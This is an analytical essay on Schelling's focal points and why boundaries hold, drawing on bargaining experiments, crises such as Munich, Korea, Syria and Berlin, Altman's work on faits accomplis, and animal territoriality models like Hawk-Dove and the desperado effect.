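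If the herders each look for a best reply, they need to be confident about what the other will do, and a small change in the stakes could upset that confidence. Agreeing that they have a common problem may be enough if they both think as a team. Other experimenters have tried to encourage team thinking by making the players' common interest highly visible. Coordination improved, but the conflict between the players still reduced it somewhat.

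### When each side has its own obvious line

The stream and the middle are rival focal points, and laboratory bargainers often face a similar choice. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, two people divided 100 points, each worth a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize. Suppose one prize is $20 and the other $5. An equal split of the points gives each person a 50 percent chance of winning. Giving 20 points to the person with the larger prize and 80 to the other equalizes their expected winnings at $4.

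Nash's solution gives each person 50 points, whatever their prizes are. In experiments, people who knew only their own prizes usually agreed on this split. When both people knew both prizes, they often moved towards equal expected winnings. A further experiment showed that this happened only if the person with the smaller prize knew both amounts. Whether an outcome is focal therefore depends on whether the person who would benefit from it knows enough to point it out.

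Mehta, Starmer and Sugden used playing cards to set up rival ways to split money. Two people were randomly dealt four aces and four twos between them, and the four aces together were worth £10. They had to pool their aces and each state, without conferring, how much of the £10 they wanted. When each had two aces, 95 percent asked for £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, they could split the money equally or take £2.50 for each ace.

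About half of the people in each position asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, but 12 percent of those with three aces asked for £7.50. Another 24 percent of the three-ace group asked for £6, a round number between the two obvious answers. This may have looked like a reasonable compromise, but anyone who asked for £6 got nothing if their partner asked for £5.

Where people come from can also affect which answer seems obvious. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave pairs from India and the United States a choice between one equal and two unequal outcomes. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a label that highlighted an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a label on the equal one.

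Some cues single out a player rather than an outcome. In a game studied by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players had to coordinate on an outcome that gave one of them 600 points and the other 200. They reached the first player's favourite outcome only 19 percent of the time. This rose to 62 percent when that player moved first, although the second player couldn't see the move, and to 96 percent when the first player could send a non-binding message. Gender can also be a cue. In Håkan Holm's experiments in Sweden, both men and women chose their own favourite outcome more often when they knew they were playing against a woman. This made it easier for mixed pairs to coordinate and harder for two women.

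A party can try to make its own line the obvious one. Schelling pointed out that a committee dividing costs has already narrowed its choices if its instructions use the word "taxes" instead of "dues", or if its staff have prepared figures on national income. In one of his puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25 without talking. Most chose to split it in proportion to income, paying $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split. Someone who dislikes the obvious answer can therefore make it less prominent by adding other information.

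People may also sincerely believe in whichever line suits them. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng leave the question of whether people steer towards cues that favour them to future research, and cite 1997 work by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein that linked failures to agree with self-serving biases. If the western herder is certain that everyone stops at streams, and his neighbour is certain that everyone divides things equally, they will fight over 7 fields. The fight gives each an expected value of 40 fields, although either line would have given both of them more.

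### Moving the river

A determined party can also change the landscape. *Parable of the Dammed*, a fable posted on LessWrong, begins with two families who end a long feud by accepting a river as their border. A couple from one family then start dropping stones into the water on their own side. This pushes the current against the opposite bank and gradually shifts the river into their neighbours' land.

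The fable has several endings. If the couple work too fast, their neighbours attack the dam and the feud resumes, now without a river that both families trust. If the couple's descendants work slowly enough, nobody notices, and the other family eventually dies out. In most versions, the neighbours notice but do not want another war, so they build a dam of their own, and the families keep raising their dams until both are bankrupt.

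"Fallbacks, Focal Points and Retreat" compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. Suppose the herders' stream runs after field 57 if the western herder has the taller dam, and after field 43 if his neighbour does. The western herder has spent the equivalent of 20 fields on his dam, and the eastern herder 21. If the western herder stops building, he ends up with 43 − 20 = 23. If he spends 2 more, he ends up with 57 − 22 = 35. He therefore builds, which gives his neighbour the same reason to build. By this stage, even the winner is worse off than if the two had fought at the start.

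One reader doubted that a dam could move the focal point, arguing that damming the river breaks the agreement, so both families would expect conflict rather than a new border. This seems right if the neighbours notice the dam and regard it as cheating. The objection doesn't apply when the river moves so slowly that each generation takes its course for granted.

Another reader suggested that each family could pay the other not to build. The payments might cancel out, but they would give both families something to lose by cheating. Other readers pointed out that a family could take the money and build anyway, so the arrangement needs trust or someone to hold the payments. The herders can take a simpler precaution by using the stream to find the line and then writing down that it runs after field 57. Neither would then gain land by moving the water, though they would still have to watch for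 a neighbour who moves the field markers.

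## Why a retreat stops at one line and not the next

Writing down that the border runs after field 57 doesn't give either herder a reason to stay behind it. Suppose the western herder's animals appear on field 58 and stay there. The eastern herder had 43 fields and now has 42, which is still better than the 40 he expects from a fight. He could lose field 59 as well and still prefer peace. If he considers only the field in dispute, he will always give way, and the border at the stream won't hold.

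Schelling argues that giving way changes what each side expects next. A bargainer who demands 60 percent of a sum and comes down to 50 can hold firm there. If he comes down to 49, the other side assumes that he will keep conceding. A line where a retreat can end this way is a stopping place, like the river for Schelling's army.

### What a crossing reveals about each side

The argument is that if an army gives up the river, its enemy will expect it to keep retreating and so be encouraged to go on. But an attacker that advances past the river also gives the defender a reason to fight, because the defender concludes that the attacker's demands have no limit. Schelling thought that an attacker could push its enemy back as far as the river without giving that impression.

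One herder can seem willing to yield without the other seeming greedy, and the reverse is also possible. If a drought forces the eastern herder to sell some animals and abandon field 58, the western herder may conclude that his neighbour would give up more, even though nobody has attacked him. If the western herder takes field 58 while his neighbour is away, he looks greedy, even though his neighbour hasn't yielded anything.

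Myerson mentions Munich in connection with the sanctity of recognised borders, and the aftermath of the 1938 agreement illustrates both inferences. Britain and France let Germany annex the mainly German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had based his claim on language, which implied a limit. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, where most people spoke Czech, and by the end of the month Britain had promised to defend Poland. Hitler seems to have judged Britain and France by their conduct at Munich, and he expected them to stay out of a war over Poland. He was wrong, partly because his occupation of Prague had changed what they expected of him.

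### When it pays to stand and when it pays to press on

Suppose the eastern herder refuses to give up field 58, and there is an even chance that his neighbour will then withdraw. Otherwise they fight. Standing at the stream is worth

40 + ½ × 3 = 41.5.

If he yields and his neighbour is content with one field, he ends up with 42. If his neighbour comes back for more, he can still make a stand after field 58, but nothing marks that line, so his neighbour will probably not believe him. With a one-in-ten chance that the neighbour withdraws, a stand there is worth 40 + 1/10 × 2 = 40.2. He should therefore stand at the stream unless he thinks his neighbour is at least 72 percent likely to be content with one field.

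Fear of the next demand gives the eastern herder a reason to stand only if he also believes that his neighbour might withdraw. If he were sure that his neighbour would fight, standing would be worth 40, and he could get at least that by yielding now and fighting later, as long as the lost fields didn't make his neighbour stronger. He has more reason to believe that a stand might work at the stream than anywhere beyond it.

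Taking one field beyond a stream looks greedier than taking one field beyond an unmarked line because a modest neighbour would rarely cross the stream. Suppose one neighbour in five is grasping and takes another field whenever he can, while the rest are modest and only want a settled border. Where nothing marks the line, both kinds might ask for one more field, because 57 looks no more final than 58. The eastern herder learns nothing from the request, and there is still an 80 percent chance that the neighbour will be content. A modest neighbour would cross a stream only by mistake, say one time in 20. Out of 100 neighbours, all 20 grasping ones would cross and so would 4 of the 80 modest ones. Only 4 of the 24 who cross, or about 17 percent, are modest. The eastern herder should therefore give way at the unmarked line and resist at the stream, although the same field is at stake.

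By pressing on to field 60, the western herder gains 3 fields if his neighbour yields and loses the equivalent of 17 if they fight. Pressing on is worthwhile only if he thinks his neighbour is more than 85 percent likely to yield.

The eastern herder might also try to push the line back to field 40, which would give him 60 fields. He would gain 17 fields if it worked and lose only 3 if it brought a fight, so a 15 percent chance of success is enough to justify trying. The table shows how confident each herder must be that the other will yield for it to be worth pushing to the far end of the bargaining range.

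| Line after field | Western herder presses on to 60 | Eastern herder presses on to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 75% | 25% |
| 57 | 85% | 15% |

The two figures in each row add up to 100 percent, so the main threat to a line that favours one herder is the other herder, who has little to lose. To hold the stream after field 57, the western herder needs an almost unquestioned reputation for standing firm. Heavier losses from fighting would help him. If each herder lost 25 fields' worth in a fight instead of 10, the figures for the stream would be 64 and 36 percent.

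A line can also hold when each side knows whether the other is grasping. Myerson describes two players who first play a game in which each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, and then play his friendly-or-aggressive game. On the scale used earlier for the second game, a player who is aggressive in the first game gets 50 instead of 30. But if both players expect any aggression to end their friendship, she then gets 20 instead of 50 in the second game. She would gain 20 and lose 30, so she stays friendly.

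But both players suffer if the friendship ends, so after a trivial offence both would gain by agreeing to overlook it. Myerson notes that people can escape from mutual aggression if they jointly affirm their friendship or have a leader who coordinates them. If that is easy, an offender loses less by crossing the line, so the line is weaker.

### Gas, Korea and the atomic bomb

Schelling applied his argument to the limits that governments observe in war. He wrote that the Korean War staying limited and nobody using gas in the Second World War were better evidence that war can have limits than all his reasoning. He meant his theory to show where to look for those limits. He expected them to differ in kind from the alternatives, because opponents who can't talk freely have no way to agree on a matter of degree.

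"No gas" is such a limit. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only for defending forces. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind.

Schelling's claim about gas needs qualifying. Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other on the battlefield, but Japan used it in China, and Germany used it to murder prisoners in its camps. Historians generally explain the restraint in Europe by fear of retaliation, poor preparation, many officers' dislike of the weapon, and a 1925 treaty banning its use. Japan's conduct supports the first explanation, since "no gas" was just as simple a rule in China, but the Chinese could not reply in kind. Simplicity may still explain why governments that feared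 retaliation used no gas in battle rather than a little.

Schelling pointed to the sea around the Korean peninsula and the river along most of its northern border. Within the peninsula he saw two possible stopping places. One was the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South, and the other was the narrow "waist" farther north. He thought both sides would have recognised that an advance or retreat to the waist might be the last.

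The 38th parallel did little to stop an army that expected to win. North Korean troops crossed it southward in June 1950, United Nations troops crossed it northward that autumn, Chinese and North Korean troops crossed it southward around the new year, and United Nations troops crossed it again in the spring of 1951. In their autumn advance, the United Nations forces continued past the peninsula's narrow waist towards the Chinese border. China had warned American troops not to cross the parallel, and it entered the war after they did. China seems to have inferred that an attacker who crossed one line would not stop at the next, but historians disagree about whether a halt at the waist would have kept it out, and some think Mao had already decided to fight.

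By the middle of 1951, the front had settled near the parallel. In the truce talks, the Communist side at first asked for the parallel, while the United Nations side insisted on the front, which was easier to defend. The armistice line of 1953 followed the front, crossing the parallel at an angle, even though the parallel was the most famous line on the map. The front was arguably prominent too, since both sides could see it. But if the parallel, the waist and the front all count as prominent, the theory would have fitted almost any result.

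Other limits in Korea held better. American aircraft generally avoided bases inside China, and China did not attack American bases in Japan. Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters against American aircraft, and American officials who knew this kept quiet. If either government had announced it, people on both sides might have expected a much wider war. Breaking a limit in secret does not change what people expect, provided that the side that discovers it has a reason to say nothing.

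The United States also fought in Korea without using atomic weapons. Schelling thought that a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to keep than complete abstention, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Historians give other reasons for the restraint in Korea, including the small American stockpile, a lack of suitable targets, objections from allies, and fear that the Soviet Union would join the war. But John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state in 1953, wanted to break down the distinction between atomic and ordinary weapons. He would have had little reason to want this unless the distinction was restraining his own government, so it is better evidence for Schelling's view than the fact that the weapons were not used.

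A recognised stopping place can also make starting a fight more tempting. Schelling argued that the United States would be readier to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it expected the exchange to stay limited. The Soviet Union might therefore refuse to discuss limits to keep the Americans cautious. Similarly, if both herders know that any quarrel will stop at the next stream, each risks less by starting one.

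### Taking the field nobody will fight for

Attackers rarely announce that they are about to cross a river, and they can use what *Credible Commitments* calls "salami tactics", taking steps too small to trigger the defender's threatened response.

Small steps don't help if the defender treats them like large ones. The western herder should expect to gain from taking field 58 alone only if he thinks his neighbour is more than 94 percent likely to yield, because he gains just 1 field and still risks losing the equivalent of 17. Three steps that each have a 95 percent chance of success will all succeed about 86 percent of the time, barely above the 85 percent he needs for a single jump to field 60. Taking the fields one at a time benefits him only if his neighbour is much less willing to fight over one field than over three, which is usually the case.

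The eastern herder can make even a small theft unprofitable without threatening a certain full-scale fight. A confrontation with a 6 percent chance of turning into a full-scale fight is enough to deter the theft of one field. If he responds this way to the loss of field 58, he loses only another 0.12 of a field on average, so the threat is much easier to believe than a vow to risk everything.

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a state that tries to take something and another that sets red lines, which are limits it threatens to defend. The challenger looks for a *fait accompli*, a gain it can seize without asking, so that its opponent must accept the loss or escalate. Such advances succeed most easily where a red line is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

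A line is arbitrary here if nothing sets it apart from the points on either side, like a border after field 57 on a strip with no stream. A line can be morally arbitrary without being arbitrary in this sense. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013) criticized as morally arbitrary the American red line against chemical weapons in Syria, where more than 70,000 people had already died by the United Nations' count. Schelling's argument about "no gas" suggests that such a line could still be clear enough to work.

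Syria crossed the line anyway with a large sarin attack in August 2013. The United States did not carry out the air strikes it had threatened, but this did not lead straight to further demands. Syria still had reason to fear an attack, so for a while the United States could offer to call it off in return for concessions, and Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. Its forces later used chemical weapons again.

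An imprecise line lets each side claim that it has not crossed it. FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) compares Korea's Demilitarized Zone with Doklam, which is near the disputed point where China, India and Bhutan meet. Small transgressions along China's southwestern boundary are common, and the governments almost always manage them peacefully. In Korea, large forces stand only 2.5 miles apart across an unmistakable line, and a few hundred soldiers crossing it would cause far more alarm. A clear line therefore prevents small encroachments better, but it makes an accidental crossing more dangerous.

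An incomplete line forbids some ways of advancing and leaves others open. If the eastern herder threatens to fight anyone who grazes animals on field 58, his neighbour can still dig a well there without triggering the threat. Maass (2025) describes a similar gap in international law, which draws a fairly clear line against armed force but leaves states other ways to undermine another country's statehood. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, one of Altman's two case studies, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city without attacking the troops there. The Western powers sent supplies by air, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting first.

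A line is unverifiable if the defender can't tell whether the other side has crossed it. His other case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, but the Soviets shipped them in secret, and Kennedy learned of them only when a spy plane photographed the sites.

According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman's published study counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. States took territory this way far more often than by threats. Altman found that two thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. That share would be more informative if we knew how much of the world's disputed land consists of gray areas. He also found that seizures of gray areas more often gained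 territory without provoking war.

Dan Altman's later data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have persisted. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. States now more often seize a small area and try to avoid war. Many wars since 1945 have nevertheless begun with a seizure whose planners misjudged the response. They presumably expected the other side to tolerate a small loss, but it saw the seizure as crossing a boundary it would fight to hold.

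According to slides on the subject from NSI (2018), a research company, warning the other side through a clear declared policy is "no panacea", and a tripwire is often a better defence. The small Western garrison in Berlin was a tripwire. It couldn't have defeated the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have drawn its own governments into the fighting. The eastern herder could build a hut on field 58 and sleep there, so that his neighbour could not take the field without confronting him. But a tripwire can itself be a provocation, according to the same slides. If the western herder thinks the border runs behind the hut, the hut will look to him much like a first step across the stream.

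### Hating to lose a field

Perhaps people defend a line simply because they hate to lose what they have. Psychologists call this loss aversion. People compare outcomes with a reference point, usually what they already have, and mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, about twice as much in many experiments.

Loss aversion makes an attacker more careful. The western herder starts with 57 fields. If he provokes a fight and wins, he ends up with the equivalent of 90 fields, a gain of 33. If he loses, he ends up at −10, a loss of 67, which feels like 134. On average, a fight feels like a loss of 50.5. To risk that for 3 more fields, he must be more than 94 percent sure that his neighbour will yield, compared with 85 percent without loss aversion.

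Loss aversion does not make the defender braver, though. For the eastern herder, who starts with 43 fields, the same calculation shows that a fight feels like a loss of 29.5 and giving up field 58 feels like a loss of 2. If he thinks his neighbour will be content with that field, he should refuse only if he is at least 93 percent sure that the neighbour will withdraw, compared with 67 percent without loss aversion. Loss aversion will make him defend field 58 more fiercely only if he thinks about the field and forgets what a fight would put at risk, as people in a quarrel often do.

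The two accounts also differ on which lines people defend. Loss aversion would make a herder resist at whatever line he has grown used to, with or without a stream, while expectations would make him resist at the stream even if he reached it only yesterday. The territorial board game with the coloured halves favours expectations, because the opponents settled exactly along the colour line although nobody had held it before the game. Loss aversion may have helped keep them there afterwards. Altman's gray areas fit both accounts, since an ambiguous border weakens expectations and also leaves people unsure what they have to lose.

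The psychological habit may exist partly because it is useful. The forum post *anchoring for coordination* suggests this about anchoring, the tendency to let the first number mentioned influence one's judgement. Someone who follows an anchor may get a worse bargain than she could have had, but she is more likely to get a bargain at all. A herder who dislikes retreating past streams but can't say why might do better for the same reason. The post offers no evidence that the habit arose this way.

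People also draw lines to restrain themselves, which the blogger Scott Alexander popularised as "Schelling fences" in 2012. Suppose a drink gives a man 10 units of pleasure tonight and 15 units of suffering tomorrow, but tonight he counts anything in the future at half its value. The drink seems worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 to him, so he takes it. If he believes that drinking tonight means drinking on the next ten nights as well, each of those nights adds a net loss of 5. He counts the total of 50 as 25, which outweighs tonight's gain, so he refuses. "No drinks" is a better fence than "two drinks" because he could always find a reason for a third.

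In this case he has no attacker's intentions to judge. He stops because of a prediction about his own later behaviour, the same prediction that an enemy makes about an army that has given up the river. If such fences work, a prediction about the defender's later behaviour can be enough to keep a line stable.

An experiment could separate dislike of loss from fear of the next demand by varying how a player loses a field. In the first version, the player loses it to a flood. In the second, an opponent takes it and can return for more. In the third, an opponent takes it but can't return, because the game ends once the player has decided whether to pay to get it back. Players have that choice in all three versions, and loss aversion predicts that they would pay about the same in each. If they paid much more when the opponent could return, and more still when he had crossed a marked line to take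 the field, the result would strongly support Schelling's explanation.

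## Ownership conventions and landmarks between territories

The herders have so far treated every step across their border as a possible start to a war. People respect most boundaries with much less thought. A commuter who sees an umbrella hanging on someone else's chair doesn't take it, even though the two have made no agreement and no police officer is watching. They share a convention, a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. Many territorial animals also keep to their borders without treaties or courts.

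### Two people and one prize

Myerson uses a game of rival claimants to show how little such a rule requires. Two people meet beside something only one of them can have. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to claim it or defer. It is worth 9, and each loses 1 if they quarrel over it.

| | Second person claims | Second person defers |
|---|---|---|
| First person claims | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
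| First person defers | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

The second person does best to defer if the first is going to claim, since 0 is better than −1, and to claim if the first is going to defer. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which the first person takes the prize and another in which the second does. Myerson interprets these as two states of ownership. The owner doesn't have to guard the prize, because the other person expects to lose by claiming it.

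The game also has a wasteful equilibrium, in which nobody knows whose prize it is. Suppose the second person claims with probability *p*. Deferring gives the first person nothing, and claiming gives him on average

9 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = 9 − 10*p*.

This is positive if *p* is below 0.9 and negative if it is above. He is willing to do either only when *p* is exactly 0.9. The same is true of the second person, so in this equilibrium each claims nine times in ten. In 100 meetings, they both claim about 81 times and lose 162 between them. Exactly one of them claims about 18 times, and those prizes are also worth 162, so on average they gain nothing. A better prize doesn't help, because people then claim more often. If it were worth 99, each would claim 99 times in 100 and still average nothing.

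Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, uses a puzzle from the economist Kaushik Basu to show what can determine which of these outcomes occurs. A visitor who will never see her taxi driver again pays him after she has got out of the car. Fear of a quarrel alone would not explain why she pays, since the driver could just as easily pick a quarrel with a pedestrian who never rode with him. Myerson imagines that the passenger's $20 has fallen on the ground between her and the driver, and that on the next street a pedestrian has dropped $20 in front of another driver. The choices and payoffs are the same on both streets, but both people expect the driver to pick up the money on the first street and the pedestrian to pick it up on the second. These expectations can lead to different outcomes because the game has more than one equilibrium.

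If neither person knew whose money it was, they might argue. Suppose arguing costs each of them $1 a minute, and either can give up at any time. In the wasteful equilibrium, they argue for almost ten minutes on average and together lose about as much money as they are arguing over.

The two players could ask a friend to toss a coin instead. In the game with the prize of 9, each would then average 4.5, and neither would gain by defying the result if he expected the other to follow it. But this works only if the loser can't insist on another toss. Unfair rules can be equilibria too. Myerson gives the examples of a bully who claims everything while everyone else gives way, and of whole classes of people who defer to other classes.

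He extends the game to a field of fruit bushes, with one player living to the north, the other to the south, and an old fence across the middle. The fence is too small to stop anyone, but it is the most conspicuous thing in the field, so each player picks fruit only on his own side. Then a bush grows through the fence. Suppose each side has five other bushes, and each bush yields fruit worth 9 a day. Both players may claim the bush in the fence every day and lose 1 each time, because each believes that if he ever stood aside, the other would expect to take everything. Each therefore accepts a loss of 1 a day to protect fruit worth 45 a day. Taking turns at the bush would be better for both, but they would first have to agree that standing aside there doesn't mean giving up the other bushes.

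### Owner fights, intruder retreats

Biologists study ownership with a similar game called Hawk-Dove. The animals don't need to reason about each other, because behaviour that works better leads to more offspring and so spreads. A hawk fights for a prize, and a dove retreats if the other animal fights. *V* is the value of winning and *C* is the harm from losing a fight. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and two doves share the prize or are equally likely to get it. The table shows what each kind of animal gets on average.

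| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

Suppose *V* is 6 and *C* is 10, so that a fight between hawks is worth −2 to each. If the animals ignore who arrived first, the population settles at playing hawk 60 percent of the time, and each animal averages 1.2 per meeting.

In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker studied the rule "owner fights, intruder retreats", which they called Bourgeois, for animals that know which role they are in. If the prize is worth *V* = 6 and losing a fight does harm *C* = 10, animals that all follow the rule and are owners half the time average 3 each. An intruder that fights anyway averages (*V* − *C*)/2, or −2, instead of 0, and an owner that breaks the rule risks a prize it could have kept. The rule is therefore stable if *V* is less than *C*. If *V* were 12, an intruder would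 average 1 by fighting and would do better to ignore the rule.

Myerson's game doesn't need this condition, because neither player gets the prize if both claim it, however valuable it is. In Hawk-Dove, one of the fighters wins, so a large enough prize makes fighting worthwhile. Much of what follows depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

A rule also has to spread before everyone can expect others to follow it. *Focal Coordination and Language in Human Evolution* (Myerson, 2024) compares individuals who follow an owner rule with others who ignore it. With a prize of 9 and a conflict cost of 1, followers average 0.25 when they are a tenth of the population and the others average 0, so the rule can spread from a small start. Once everyone follows it, the average is 4.5, and someone who always claimed the prize would get 4, so the rule can persist.

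But the same calculation works for many other rules. "Whoever is facing the sun retreats" could work, as long as both animals can see which of them that is. So could "owner retreats, intruder fights", which biologists call the paradoxical solution. In Hawk-Dove, its mathematics is the same as the owner rule's. If two rules compete and sometimes assign the territory to different animals, followers of the more common rule fight less often, and that rule takes over.

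Animals almost never follow the paradoxical rule, under which owners give way to intruders. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two reported cases, a social spider and a captive fish called the goldeye, while owners have the advantage in species from sea urchins to mammals. Maynard Smith suggested that the rule is rare because everyone following it would keep losing one home and looking for the next, with no time to breed. The basic game leaves this out because it treats each meeting separately.

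### Intruders with nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, raised a different objection, to the owner rule itself. In the standard game *V* and *C* are fixed, but in nature both depend on how other animals behave. Where everyone respects ownership, a winner keeps its territory for a long time, so winning is worth more. An animal that fights and loses also gives up less, because it would have had little hope of getting a territory if it had retreated.

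Suppose an owner can expect to raise 10 young. An intruder who retreats has one chance in 20 of finding an empty territory, so he can expect 0.5. If he fights, he either takes the territory or dies, with even odds, so he can expect 5. Compared with retreating, winning gains him 9.5 young (*V*), while dying loses him only the 0.5 he could have expected (*C*). Even if the owner were much stronger and the intruder had only one chance in ten of winning, he could expect 1 by fighting, still twice what he could expect by retreating.

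Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It occurs only when territories last, animals can't reproduce without one, and empty ones are rare. None of these conditions holds for the speckled wood butterfly. Males defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, which move or vanish within hours while new ones appear, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. A male who gives way can soon find another patch, so the owner rule could be stable in this species. Grafen concludes that the rule can settle only disputes whose outcome doesn't matter very much to the animals.

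Size can create desperados too, if adults stop growing and only the winners of fights breed. Under a rule that favours the larger animal, the smallest would lose every dispute for the rest of its life, so it has no reason to accept the rule. Grafen calls a difference between opponents "divisive" if respecting it would leave some individuals permanently on the losing side. Age is different because the young grow old. A young animal that defers now can expect others to defer to it later, and fighting would risk that future. A rule in favour of the young would fail because the old could not expect to benefit from it later.

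For the conjecture about boundaries, this means that a party with nowhere to retreat has little reason to respect the line. Suppose the herders have settled on 50 fields each when a third herder arrives with no land. If he fights the eastern herder for his 50 fields, with even odds and the usual cost of 10, he can expect

½ × 50 − 10 = 15.

If he respects the border, he gets nothing. The western herder faces the same neighbour and the same odds, but he would risk his own 50 fields. A fight for the whole strip is worth 40 to him, less than the 50 he already has, so he stays at home.

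A small plot would not be enough to change the newcomer's mind. If he had 20 fields and would lose them in a defeat, the fight would be over 70 fields and worth 25 to him, more than the 20 he already has. He needs at least 30 fields before peace is as good for him as fighting. More damaging fights could also deter him. If a fight did each side damage equal to the loss of 25 fields, even the landless herder would gain nothing by attacking. But if the damage is the loss of a future, as it is for Grafen's animals, it will be smallest for those who have least.

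Critch wanted a protected home so that threats could not change a party's fallback. Grafen's argument implies that the party on the other side of the line also has an interest in that home, because a neighbour who has one has something to lose by fighting. The argument also casts doubt on Myerson's bullies. The people who always defer to them have no stake in the arrangement and put up with it only because the model gives them no chance of winning a fight. Some of them would presumably fight if they had even a modest chance of winning.

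### When waiting becomes worthwhile

Kokko and her colleagues accepted that *V* and *C* depend on how everyone behaves, but they doubted that desperation alone could explain why owners and intruders act differently, because a territory matters just as much to the owner who might lose it. They modeled animals over their whole lives. Young animals start as floaters, which have no territory. They inspect occupied territories and take over empty ones when an owner dies. If an owner and a floater are both willing to fight, they do, and the loser may die.

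In this model, fighting improves the prospects of the floaters who don't fight. Suppose two territories fall empty each year and 10 floaters are waiting for them. Each floater then has a 20 percent chance of getting one. If fights kill half of the floaters, the chance for the rest rises to 40 percent, so a floater has more reason to wait when others fight. Owners, by contrast, have more reason to fight for their territory, because it is more valuable when there are fewer challengers. Owners and floaters can therefore behave differently even if they are equally strong.

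In the model, the paradoxical rule can be stable whenever full respect for owners is, but populations rarely evolve it. Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates of finding territories, and started each population with everyone fighting. In 592 cases, the population ended with full or partial respect for ownership, and in 398 everyone went on fighting. The paradoxical rule needed very unusual conditions. It won in only 10 cases, where owners died from causes other than fighting on average 44 times as fast as floaters. These counts aren't estimates of how common each outcome should be in nature, since real species don't have randomly chosen death rates.

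The 398 cases support Grafen. Fighting persists when floaters die young, owners live long and territories are hard to find, which are roughly the conditions that produce desperados. Under partial respect, owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them. In one example, floaters challenge in about 40 percent of encounters. If the animals also differ in strength, 94 percent of owners are strong fighters but only 48 percent of floaters are, and challenges fall to about 23 percent. Ownership is then a sign of strength, so floaters defer to owners both by convention and for fear of losing.

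A convention of respecting ownership is hard to detect in the field. According to Grafen, an animal without a territory must approach owners to learn which places are empty and which owners are weak. Its many quick retreats look like respect for ownership, but they may only be preparation for one serious fight. But a researcher who counts only fights misses the respect that prevents them. In a study of cichlid fish that Kokko and colleagues describe, the researcher left out encounters in which intruders retreated, which made up 95 percent of the total. Even the evidence from the speckled wood butterfly is disputed. The first study, in 1978, found that residents always won, but a careful later experiment suggested that more aggressive males had accumulated as residents.

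### Where one territory ends

A neighbour can know that an animal owns a territory without knowing where the territory stops. Morrell and Kokko (2003), in *Adaptive strategies of territory formation*, modelled animals that choose whether to return to a place where they have fought. If the place is worth little compared with the harm from fighting, both can do better by avoiding it, which leaves a gap between them. Otherwise one animal, usually the winner, returns and the other stays away, so fights determine the border without a landmark.

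The same year, Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Eldridge Adams published a model of whether neighbours could adopt landmarks as a stable convention instead. The herders' example shows why unequal neighbours might. Suppose they can either accept the stream after field 57 as their border or skirmish until the border reflects their strength, losing the equivalent of 10 fields each. The eastern herder should accept his 43 fields unless skirmishing would bring him more than 53, so he can be somewhat stronger than his neighbour and still prefer the border that gives him less land.

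Some animals use landmarks to divide territory. Male cicada-killer wasps defend small patches of ground. When Perri Eason and colleagues gave them artificial landmarks, in experiments published in 1999, the males used these as borders and fought less. Pairs of a cichlid fish held smaller territories when researchers added landmarks, as one would expect if a clear border is worth some lost space.

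But an animal can stop at a landmark for reasons unrelated to its neighbour's expectations. *The adoption of landmarks for territorial boundaries* (Heap, Byrne and Stuart-Fox, 2012), a review, distinguishes landmarks that obstruct from landmarks that only mark. A thick hedge may block an animal's view or movement and make the ground beyond it too much effort to use. A row of pebbles does neither, but such marks can still strongly influence where borders run by changing how neighbours treat each other. Schelling's argument needs evidence from landmarks that only mark, because when a hedge stops both animals, each may simply be avoiding a difficult crossing, as it would if the other did not exist.

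Male black saddlebags dragonflies patrol the water's edge and turn back at the ends of their territories. In *The Role of Landmarks in Territory Maintenance by the Black Saddlebags Dragonfly*, Lojewski (2014) compared males that met an object blocking their flight, males that met an object of the same size and construction that didn't block it, and males with no landmark. With either object present, males turned at it far more often than anywhere else, so the border didn't depend on the obstruction.

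This is weaker evidence for Schelling than it looks, because the males, unlike the wasps, didn't seem to put less effort into defence when they had a landmark, and some ignored it. Lojewski suggests that landmarks may save effort earlier, while neighbours are still working out a border, or that males use them to keep their bearings while searching for females. If males use landmarks to keep their bearings, a male should turn at the object even when he has no neighbour. Removing the neighbour would be a simple test of this, and would show whether the border depends on both animals or only one.

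### People without a referee

The economist David Friedman applied Schelling's idea to human property in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994). He sought to explain respect for rights without assuming that the law compels it or that people think taking things is morally wrong. In his account, people without a government first settle on terms that stand out. Their agreement then stands out from the alternatives, which gives each of them a reason to keep it. As with Schelling's river, a person will then defend a small right even if doing so means losing far more than it is worth.

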